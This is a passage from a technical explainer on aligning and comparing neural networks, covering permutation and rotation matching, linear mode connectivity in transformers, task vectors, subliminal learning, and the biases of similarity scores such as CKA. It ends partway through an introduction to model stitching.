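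The algorithm needs no data and took 33 seconds for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. In a few tests with randomly reordered copies of a network, it recovered the exact order within three or four passes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching neurons by their activations, which worked about as well. They also tried learning the order by training on the loss of the averaged model, which worked slightly better but took far more computation.

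### What reordering achieved

For small networks that recognise handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, networks of normal width still had a barrier after weight matching. The barrier was smaller for wider networks and reached zero for very wide ResNets, the first time this result had been obtained for ResNets. On the larger ImageNet dataset, matching removed 67% of the barrier between two ResNet-50 models.

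*BUMP* (2026) describes this early success as limited to networks with LayerNorm and 16 to 32 times the normal width. In 2022, Jordan and others extended it to networks with batch normalisation and networks without normalisation.

Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that their method fails in narrow networks because the search misses a good order of neurons or because another kind of symmetry matters there. They also report failures early in training, with unsuitable learning rates, and in ConvNeXt, an image architecture whose neurons allow few reorderings. A failed search does not prove that no suitable order exists, so the conjecture is almost impossible to refute for a realistic network.

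Git Re-Basin gives a hand-built pair of networks that no reordering can connect. Both networks have two hidden layers and correctly decide whether x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. One tests x₂ in the first layer and x₁ in the second, and the other does the reverse. All four possible reorderings leave a loss barrier. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only networks that SGD finds. But it shows that two networks can do the same steps in a different order, which a method that matches layer 1 with layer 1 cannot correct.

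### Aligning transformers

Two transformers can also differ by a rotation of the residual stream and by invertible matrices inside the attention heads. Reordering cannot undo either difference. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* therefore fits one rotation for the whole stream, as well as an order for each layer's MLP neurons and attention heads. It compares heads through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which do not depend on a head's internal coordinates. It estimates the alignment in three ways:

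- **Activation matching** runs both models on the same data and pairs components with similar activations.
- **Weight matching** finds the rotation with a Procrustes fit to the weights that read from and write to the stream. It then solves assignment problems for the neurons and heads, and repeats the process.
- **Learned matching** starts from the weight-matching result. It mixes the two models with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the mixture's loss on training data, and adjusts the alignment by gradient descent.

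The study trained six-layer image transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer versions of GPT-2 on books. It measured these barriers:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with the stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
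| Learned matching, with the stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in how they align the stream, so the gap between them comes from the rotation. Learned matching kept almost the same order of neurons and heads as weight matching, and mainly refined the rotation. The rotation from weight matching turned the stream by angles spread evenly around the full circle, as we would expect if the two seeds had unrelated coordinates. Most of the corrections from learned matching were smaller than 45°.

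Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to public models. Their method also aligns the matrices inside each head, because averaging W_Q and W_K separately is not the same as averaging their products. They also transform both models, so that neither has to match a fixed target. Transforming only one model can produce any of the same results, but transforming both proved easier to optimise.

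| Pair of models | No alignment | Weight matching | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching barely helped on these models, although it had worked on the small transformers, and it made the barrier slightly higher for Pythia-1B. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the alignment. The models in each Pythia pair also had similar training data, since one used the original dataset and the other a version without duplicates. Li and Shen suggest that data, initialisation and the course of training may explain why OLMo did worse than Pythia at about the same size.

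Tran and colleagues found that whether two transformers connect, and how consistently, also depends on their position encoding.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which replace an MLP with several smaller networks and a gate that weights their outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) show in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that the output stays the same if we reorder the experts together with their gate weights, or add the same amount to every expert's gate score. After matching the experts, they found low barriers whether the gate used all experts, selected a few, or always included a shared one. When the gate selects only a few, an expert's behaviour on inputs sent to other experts doesn't affect the output, so two matched experts may compute different functions on those inputs.

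### What a low barrier supports

A low barrier after alignment shows that the two models lie in the same low-loss region on the data tested, but not that their matched neurons mean the same thing. Weight matching gives every neuron a partner, even a neuron with no real counterpart, and the loss of the averaged model is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't measure how well each pair matches.

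The low barriers in large language models also depend on how the researchers fitted the alignment. Li and Shen trained it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out WikiText articles. For Pythia-6.9B, the two original models had perplexities of 13.22 and 12.98, and the mixture halfway between them had a perplexity of 15.71. The mixture one-tenth of the way along the line had a perplexity of 9.72, much better than either original model. Applying a symmetry changes the outputs of every mixture while leaving those of the original models the same. The rotation alone has about 8.4 million free parameters in this model, so training the alignment probably also adapted the mixtures to WikiText.

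Results on other tasks fit this explanation. The barrier for Pythia-1B was only 0.23, but on a set of science questions the original model scored 83.9% and the aligned mixture scored 64.4%. On questions about physical common sense, the scores were 71.0% and 56.4%, compared with 54.4% for averaging without alignment. Li and Shen attribute the losses to the alignment's limited training and to the absence of such tasks from that training.

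Even without a trained alignment, two neurons can have the same activations on all the data and different activations on other inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical activations, and exchanging them does not change the loss. Their activations differ on an input such as (1, 0). *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) shows that such approximate symmetries are common when a layer's inputs occupy only a few dimensions.

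In some networks, some of the weights are constants that stay the same for every seed. The constants let a particular neuron learn some features with smaller weights. Training can then assign the same feature to the same neuron in every run, so we can average the models without aligning them. But this works only if the constants make a difference on the actual inputs. For example, a neuron that cannot read one pixel may recover its value from neighbouring pixels and so still be able to learn any of the features.

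In very wide networks, a low barrier may not require matched neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making two models wider can be enough to connect them without reordering their neurons, after a correction to the scale of their outputs. The merged network then behaves like an ensemble, which combines the two models' outputs, even though its neurons are averages of unrelated ones.

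If a matching pairs neurons that represent the same features, it should be consistent across more than two models. If neuron 5 in A matches neuron 8 in B, and neuron 8 in B matches neuron 2 in C, then neuron 5 in A should match neuron 2 in C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence comes from pairs of models, with a new reordering of neurons for each pair. It found that the barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, which suggests that one consistent reordering may exist for wide networks.

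Models can also remain recognisably different after alignment. Truong and Phan used a Procrustes fit to move the final layer of each of their five digit-classifying networks into the coordinates of each of the others. In all 20 combinations, they could tell which network the layer came from by the pattern of scores it produced for each digit.

A high barrier can be more informative about mechanism than a low one. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models with no linear connection have dissimilar mechanisms. This result has to allow for symmetries, since the toy twins have the same mechanism but a barrier between them before alignment. It also does not imply that connected models have similar mechanisms.

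Weights can also be compared without matching. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict the similarity of two models' layers from the weights leading up to them. Its input format removes the effects of neuron order and of coordinates inside heads. The predictions helped to find corresponding layers in models outside its training data, but they estimate ordinary similarity scores and so have the same limits.

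### Models that share a parent

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that low-loss straight lines commonly appear between two models after an alignment, or when the models share the early part of their training, in which case no alignment is necessary.

The standard experiment comes from Frankle and others, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies further with the data in different random orders. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the copies had no barrier between them if they had shared the first 3% of training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they had to share about 20%. Sharing only the initial weights was not enough for these networks, so using the same seed does not guarantee that two models have the same coordinates.

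We can partly explain why further training preserves coordinates. Suppose a rotation or another continuous symmetry moves the weights along a path θ(t). The loss L is constant on this path, so its slope there is zero:

∇L · θ′(t) = 0

The gradient is at right angles to any path of weights that compute the same function, so a small step of gradient descent does not move the weights along that path. Larger steps can cause some drift, and so can Adam, which changes the gradient's direction. Swapping two neurons takes more than drift, because each neuron's weights would have to move all the way to the other's. This argument covers only changes that leave the function the same, so training can still turn a feature's direction if that reduces the loss.

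Checkpoints from the same run support this account. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* followed pairs of networks through training and found that one reordering kept the barrier between them low at every step. If neurons often exchanged roles during training, one reordering could not fit all the checkpoints. Ainsworth and colleagues mention a related result by Benzing and others, who connected two networks as they were before training, using a reordering computed at the end of training.

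### Task vectors and reused dictionaries

Subtracting a parent's weights from those of its fine-tuned copy gives a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_parent

Ilharco and others showed in 2022 that adding a task vector to the original model improves its performance on the task, and that adding several can improve several tasks at once. Subtracting one can remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little effect on general language ability.

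This result would be hard to explain if fine-tuning scrambled the coordinates, because the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the parent's would then mostly reflect which neurons had moved. Adding that difference to the parent along with others would damage the model. Ilharco and others used only models fine-tuned from the same parent. Li and Shen describe merging independently trained models as significantly harder.

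Models fine-tuned from the same parent can still have a high barrier between them. Juneja and others found this in 2022 for some copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task. The copies on one side of the barrier tended to rely on which words two sentences shared, while those on the other side made more use of syntax. The barrier reflected a difference in what the models had learned, so realigning the coordinates would be the wrong remedy.

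SAEs provide a more direct test of shared directions, because an SAE's encoder and decoder directions are fixed and it fails if the activations rotate substantially. Kissane and others reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base model usually reconstruct the activations of its chat version well, and vice versa. This held for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B.

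Good reconstruction shows that the old directions still span most of the activity in the new model, but not that each feature is active for the same reasons or has the same effect on the output. An old dictionary has no entries for features that appeared during chat training, which is one reason to train a crosscoder on both models.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and others described a less expected effect of a shared parent. They instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything related to the preference, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different parents.

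Cloud and others call this subliminal learning, and a short calculation shows how it can depend on the shared starting weights θ₀:

1. A small update u changes the first model's weights to θ₀ + u. On an input x, its outputs change by about Ju, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
2. The second model starts at θ₀ and learns to copy the first model's outputs on x. To reduce half the squared difference, its first gradient step is ηJᵀJu, where η is the step size.
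3. The dot product of this step with the original update is u·(ηJᵀJu) = η|Ju|², which is never negative.

The second model therefore never moves against the first model's update, even if x is unrelated to the behaviour that produced that update. If the second model starts from different weights, J describes a different network, and u is no longer a meaningful direction for the second model. The result covers one small step, so it does not predict how much of a trait will transfer during a full training run.

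Subliminal learning is evidence that a weight update has the same effect in different copies of one model. The same update does not have the same effect in two models derived from different base models, even though the word "owl" has the same meaning in both.

### How to check for drift

The amount of drift depends on the training. In the multimodal model described earlier, the SAE directions drifted for images but hardly for text. The failure with Gemma 2B shows that ordinary chat training can also change activations too much for an old dictionary. Several checks can reveal such problems before we subtract weights or reuse a direction:

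1. **Check the format.** Some analysis tools fold the normalisation gains into the read matrices. If only one of the models has gone through this step, the difference between their weights will include it.
2. **Align the models anyway.** Weight matching should pair nearly every neuron with the one that has the same number. A rotation fitted to the two models' activations on the same text should be close to the identity.
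3. **Measure the loss on the straight line between the models without aligning them.** A high barrier means that either the coordinates or the computation has changed. If aligning the models removes the barrier, the coordinates are the more likely cause.
4. **Test the direction in the new model.** We can estimate the direction again from the new model's activations and calculate its cosine with the old one. Two estimates from separate halves of the data in the parent show how much of the difference is noise. Adding the old direction to the new model's activations then shows whether it still has the same effect.

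For attention heads, it is safer to subtract the invariant products described earlier than the separate matrices.

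## Similarity scores for representations

Matching weights requires two networks with corresponding layers. Activations can be compared between any two models that process the same inputs, even if one has wider layers or one takes images and the other takes their captions. A similarity score reduces the comparison to one number, usually without pairing individual neurons. The common scores differ in which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged, so they can give conflicting results for the same two models.

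### Five scores for the same activations

Suppose we run two models on the same n inputs and record one layer's activations from each in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The tables may have different numbers of columns. We first subtract each column's mean so that the scores describe how the inputs differ.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each representation such that the readings along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the narrower layer has p neurons, this gives p correlations ρ₁, …, ρₚ. A common summary is their mean square:

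CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) first computes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model. This gives two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and the score is the cosine between them when each is treated as one long vector. The same number can be computed from the neurons:

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

The bars again stand for the Frobenius norm. A variant replaces the dot product with the kernel exp(−distance²/2σ²). If σ is small, only inputs that are close together have a kernel value much above zero.

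Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation Q:

d = smallest value of |X − YQ| over all rotations Q

If one layer is narrower, we can add columns of zeros to it. Unlike the other scores, this one is 0 for a perfect match.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model, and computes the rank correlation of the two lists:

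RSA = rank correlation of dist(xᵢ, xⱼ) and dist(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i < j

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If N_X(i) is this set for input i in the first model, and N_Y(i) is the set in the second, then

mKNN = average over i of (number of inputs in both N_X(i) and N_Y(i)) / k

### Which differences count

The table shows which changes to one model's activations leave each score the same.

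| Score | Reordering neurons | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | Only if we first scale X and Y to the same size | No |
| RSA | Yes | Depends on the distance | Yes | No |
| mKNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Rotating the activations doesn't change an RSA score that uses Euclidean or cosine distances. Many studies instead use 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. Computing that correlation subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, as LayerNorm does, so a rotation can change the distance.

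Choosing a score therefore means deciding which differences between models matter. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) describes this choice as an assumption about which transformations preserve meaningful content. In a transformer, the symmetries described earlier can guide the choice. CKA ignores the same linear changes that RMSNorm allows in the residual stream, while CCA is better suited to the keys inside an attention head without rotary encoding.

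None of the five scores exactly matches the symmetries of a relu layer, which are reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by its own positive factor. If the two hidden neurons of the toy network have uncorrelated activations with equal variance, the CKA between the twins is only 0.75. CCA gives 1, but it would also give 1 if one network mixed the two neurons in a way that is not one of these symmetries.

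### A worked example

Suppose four inputs have activations in the first model at the corners of a square: (½, ½), (½, −½), (−½, ½) and (−½, −½). The two columns of X are at right angles, and each has mean 0 and length 1. The second model stretches the second column by a factor of 3, which turns the square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 3.

CCA gives 1, because each column of Y correlates perfectly with a column of X. For CKA:

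1. YᵀX is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 3), so |YᵀX|² = 1 + 9 = 10.
2. XᵀX is the identity matrix, so |XᵀX| = √2.
3. YᵀY is diag(1, 9), so |YᵀY| = √82.
4. CKA = 10/(√2 × √82) = 10/√164 ≈ 0.78.

If the second model had rotated the square instead, YᵀX would be a rotation matrix with a squared norm of 2. Both norms in the denominator would be √2, which gives a CKA of 1. The other scores can be calculated for the same four inputs:

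| Score | Second column stretched by 3 | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| mKNN with k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA with ordinary distances | 0.87 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, with X and Y scaled to norm 1 | 0.46 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour score stays at 1 because each corner's two nearest neighbours are still the adjacent corners. RSA falls because changing the square into a rectangle means the four sides are no longer equal in length.

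CKA never falls below 1/√2, or about 0.71, however far we stretch the second column. With more columns it can fall much further. If X has 100 such columns and we stretch one of them further and further, CKA approaches 1/√100 = 0.1, even though the other 99 columns are unchanged.

### Why linear CKA became the standard

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that a score should ignore rotations but not every invertible linear map. One reason is that a score that ignores all such maps can't tell representations apart when a layer has more neurons than the sample has examples. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than their training set has images, so even the whole training set would be too small.

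Their other reason comes from training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. CCA discards this information. To see how, let uᵢ be the list of readings that the n inputs give along the i-th principal direction of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance along that direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

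CCA = Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

The numerators are sums over all pairs i and j, so CKA is a version of CCA that weights each pair of directions by their variances.

To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they used each score to find the most similar layer of another copy, then checked whether the two layers were at the same depth. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten.

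| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA after discarding low-variance directions (best version) | 15.1% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| CKA with a narrow kernel | 80.6% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result made linear CKA the usual choice, but it came from convolutional networks. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of transformer encoders, all the scores passed, and the mean squared version of CCA was among the two best. The test also checks only which layer ranks first, so a score can pass even if a value such as 0.8 has no clear meaning.

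### Sensitivity to a few directions or inputs

The weighting that helped CKA find the right layer also makes it insensitive to low-variance directions. Suppose a representation has 10 directions with variance 100 and 500 directions with variance 1. The 500 low-variance directions account for a third of the total variance, but if we delete them all, the CKA with the original representation is still 0.998.

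In *Grounding representation similarity through statistical testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found this problem in trained networks. CKA failed to detect changes to a representation outside its top ten principal components, even though removing such components can significantly reduce the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. CCA was too sensitive, and the variation between random seeds overwhelmed the differences between even distant layers of a network. Ding and colleagues concluded that intuitive tests are not enough, so they built benchmarks that check scores against behaviour, using probe accuracy and accuracy on data unlike the training data.

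A few unusual inputs can also dominate the result. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical representations and moved some of the activations in one of them. If a single activation x moves further and further away, CKA approaches

(1/(n − 1)) × (|x|² / average squared length) × √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². With 10,000 inputs, an activation of typical length and D = 25, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. The two representations are the same for 9,999 of 10,000 inputs, yet their CKA is almost 0.

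The activation has to move a long way for this to happen. If it moves in a direction that the other activations do not use, a shift of 45 times the typical length lowers CKA only to 0.71. But extreme activations occur in real networks, and they can raise the score as well as lower it. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and others, which found that a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics had caused the high similarity scores among the later layers of large image networks. It is therefore worth recomputing CKA without the longest activations. In a language model, the first token is an obvious one to remove.

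Davari and colleagues also considered shifting a whole class of inputs. Suppose half the inputs belong to one class and half to another, and a flat boundary separates them. Moving one class parallel to the boundary leaves the same classifier correct, with the same margin. As the shift grows, CKA approaches

(squared length of the unmoved class's mean / average squared length) × √D

If the first factor is 0.1 and D is 16, the limit is 0.4. The next layer may not respond to the shift at all if its read directions are at right angles to the shift. Davari and colleagues also describe an optimisation procedure that can greatly raise or lower CKA while hardly changing what a network does.

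In all these cases the geometry has changed, and CKA correctly reflects that. But a low value isn't evidence that the functions differ, nor is a high value evidence that they are the same. A later section discusses how far a function determines its geometry.

Williams and others pointed out in 2021 that CKA also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This makes it risky to use CKA values to cluster models in studies that compare many of them. Procrustes distance does satisfy the inequality.

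### Chance similarity in small samples

Two unrelated representations can have a high CKA if the sample is small. To see why, suppose that X and Y contain independent random noise, with d neurons each and a variance of 1 for every neuron. With unlimited data, CKA would be 0. With n inputs, the chance level can be estimated as follows:

1. The measured covariance between a neuron in X and a neuron in Y is not exactly 0. It has a random error whose average square is 1/(n − 1).
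2. There are d² such pairs of neurons. CKA squares the errors before adding them, so they cannot cancel, and the numerator is about d²/n.
3. The covariance matrix of X with itself has d diagonal entries near 1, as well as about d² random errors of the same size as before. Its squared norm is therefore about d + d²/n, and the same holds for Y.
4. Dividing gives a chance level of about (d²/n)/(d + d²/n) = d/(n + d).

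When a layer has far fewer neurons than there are inputs, the chance level is roughly d/n, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.16 for 192 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activations usually vary along fewer effective dimensions than they have neurons, which lowers these values.

Measured CKA can still be inflated when two representations do resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations built from a shared random signal and separate noise. With unlimited data, their CKA stays below 1, but for any fixed sample, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

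The problem is severe in neuroscience, where recordings often have many more measured values than stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, the ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings. The original MEG score was therefore no evidence of a shared response to the pictures.

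The standard correction removes the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Each diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is positive in both models regardless of what they represent. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on their diagonals, and let sum(K) be the sum of all entries of K. The corrected numerator is

S(K, L) = [trace(KL) + sum(K)·sum(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·sum(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

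The first term compares the tables, and the other two account for the means. Debiased CKA is then

S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) · S(L, L))

It can be slightly negative. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it was about 0 for random and shuffled data, and small but positive for correctly paired fMRI recordings.

This correction assumes that the data include every neuron. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is too low when a study records only some of them. If each of the two representations has D effective dimensions and the study samples q neurons from each, the expected score is approximately

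true CKA / (1 + (D − 1)/q)

With 100 dimensions and 100 sampled neurons, two perfectly aligned representations would score about 0.5. Chun and colleagues correct for this by also leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. The problem mainly affects brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial layer. It also arises if someone samples neurons to save computation.

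Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no correction can completely remove the bias from CKA or the squared Procrustes distance, because neither has an unbiased estimator, one whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. They study a related measure that does have one: the distance, rather than the cosine, between the centred tables of dot products, with each dot product averaged over neurons. Its typical error depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons, but not on how many dimensions the space of possible inputs has. It also obeys the triangle inequality. Its drawback is that, unlike CKA, it depends on the overall scale of the activations.

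Other scores have different chance levels. For mKNN, an input's k neighbours in an unrelated model are effectively a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each one matches with probability k/(n − 1), so that is the chance level, whatever the width. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, it is about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues found that RSA also stays near 0 for unrelated noise, while the average correlation in CCA peaks when the number of neurons is close to the number of inputs.

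Scores that emphasise nearby inputs can need more data to become stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly sampled images and recomputed CKA. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a narrow-kernel version varied slightly more even with 30,000. The narrow kernel depends more on fine details of the particular images sampled.

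### When the inputs have symmetries

Even with unlimited data, a score can separate two codes that are equally good for every relevant task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four relu neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, but the starting angle is arbitrary. Compare two choices, using the inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°:

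- If the neurons prefer exactly these directions, each input activates one neuron. All dot products between different inputs are 0.
- If the preferred directions are turned by 45°, each input activates two neurons at 0.71. Neighbouring inputs share one active neuron, so their dot product is 0.5.

A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either code. But no rotation of the activations turns one code into the other, because rotations preserve dot products and the two codes have different ones. On these four inputs, the CKA between the two codes is 0.82.

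This choice of inputs exaggerates the difference. With inputs from all around the circle, CKA is about 0.94. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that a particular set of test inputs could hide or magnify the effect. They also found the effect in networks trained to encode images, and showed that continued training can make a code drift from one arrangement to another. The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so the starting angle can matter if a task gives the vertical a special role.

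### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The most prominent claim based on these scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and others' version proposes that networks' representations become more similar with scale, even across architectures and between image and text models, because the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Proposed reasons for the convergence include similar training data, similar training objectives and greater scale.

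Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 images and their accompanying texts from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models from five families and the texts to language models from three, which made 204 pairs. As in the original study, they computed a score for every combination of layers and kept the highest for each pair of models. Both CKA and mKNN scores were higher for more capable language models.

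Two effects could produce a rise in CKA without any convergence. The first is the chance level derived above, which rises with capability because more capable models tend to have wider layers and the sample stayed at 1,024 inputs. The ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8.

The second effect comes from keeping the highest score. Deeper models have more combinations of layers, and the maximum of many random numbers tends to be larger than the maximum of a few. Suppose that, for unrelated models, each score has mean μ and exceeds it by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²). With M combinations of layers, the probability that at least one score does so is at most M times as large:

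P(maximum ≥ μ + t) ≤ M · exp(−t²/2σ²)

The right-hand side falls to 1 at t = σ√(2 ln M), so the maximum can typically be about that far above the mean. This distance is 3.2σ for two 12-layer models (M = 144) and 3.9σ for two 48-layer models (M = 2,304). The bound grows slowly with M, and the real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. But this effect adds to a mean that is already too high in wide models.

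### Recalibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the whole procedure gives for mismatched data:

1. Shuffle the texts so that they no longer belong to the right images. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Recompute the score for every combination of layers and keep the highest, as in the real analysis.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
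4. Convert the real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Suppose a small pair of models has a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair has a score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80. The raw scores suggest strong convergence, but the calibrated scores are 0.20 for the small pair and 0.25 for the large pair. Correcting each combination of layers separately would not be enough, because the maximum of the corrected scores would still grow with depth.

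The width effect also appears in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from one family that differed only in width, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The threshold from shuffling rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

They then measured how strongly each score tracked the ability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
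|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (on fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN with k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN with k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Both corrections matter. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, but a clear trend remained until the calibration also corrected for choosing the best layers.

The trend in neighbours remained almost unchanged. The more capable a language model is, the more closely its groupings of neighbouring inputs match those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern between language models and video models, but only when the video models were large enough. Their revised claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on the same overall geometry.

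All 204 pairs of models still had a CKA significantly above chance, so this does not show that the overall geometries are unrelated. The increase with scale largely disappeared, though the correlation for linear CKA was still 0.45. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since matching the whole geometry would also match the neighbourhoods. They add that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence but cannot prove it. Their method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

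They also claim that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are, because CKA with a very narrow kernel fell to about 0 after calibration. This claim is less well supported than the main result. With such a narrow kernel, almost every input resembles only itself, so raw scores are close to 1 for any two models and a real resemblance can raise them only slightly. A sample of 1,024 inputs may also be too small, given how much narrow-kernel scores vary between samples.

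Xiong and colleagues accept that calibration by shuffling has exposed overconfident claims about similarity, but object that it does not correct for biased sampling of inputs or neurons. Shuffling shows what score to expect when there is no relationship, but not how far the score for a real relationship lies from the value unlimited data would give. The next section covers separate evidence for convergence, from Jacobian-lens vectors.

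### Agreement on individual inputs

All these scores average over a set of inputs, so they do not show on which inputs two models agree. Saha and colleagues developed a score for single inputs. They rotate the representations of many models to fit a common average, recompute the average, and repeat until it stops changing. They then apply the rotations to the models' activations on new inputs and measure how similar the activations are for each input.

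The models agreed most on clear, typical images and least on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Groups of convolutional networks and groups of transformers gave much the same ranking of images, but groups of untrained networks gave a largely unrelated one. The average score for two models could therefore depend partly on the images in the test set.

Saha and colleagues also found that how similar aligned activations appear depends heavily on the measure. Across 21 vision models, the average correlation between one model's aligned coordinates and those of the others was only 0.35 to 0.53. Yet when they took an image's activation in one model and looked for the closest of 5,000 activations in another, it belonged to the same image 64% to 87% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. The right image's activation only has to be closer than the others, so the search can succeed even when the models'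 coordinates match only moderately.

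## Fitting a map from one model to another

A similarity score measures how alike two representations are, but not whether one model can use the other's activations. We can test this by fitting a map from the first model's coordinates to the second's, sending activations or feature directions through it, and running the second model on the result. But a flexible map can succeed even when the two models have little in common.

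### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching for image networks in 2015. It joins the early layers of one network, the sender f, to the late layers of another, the receiver g:

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
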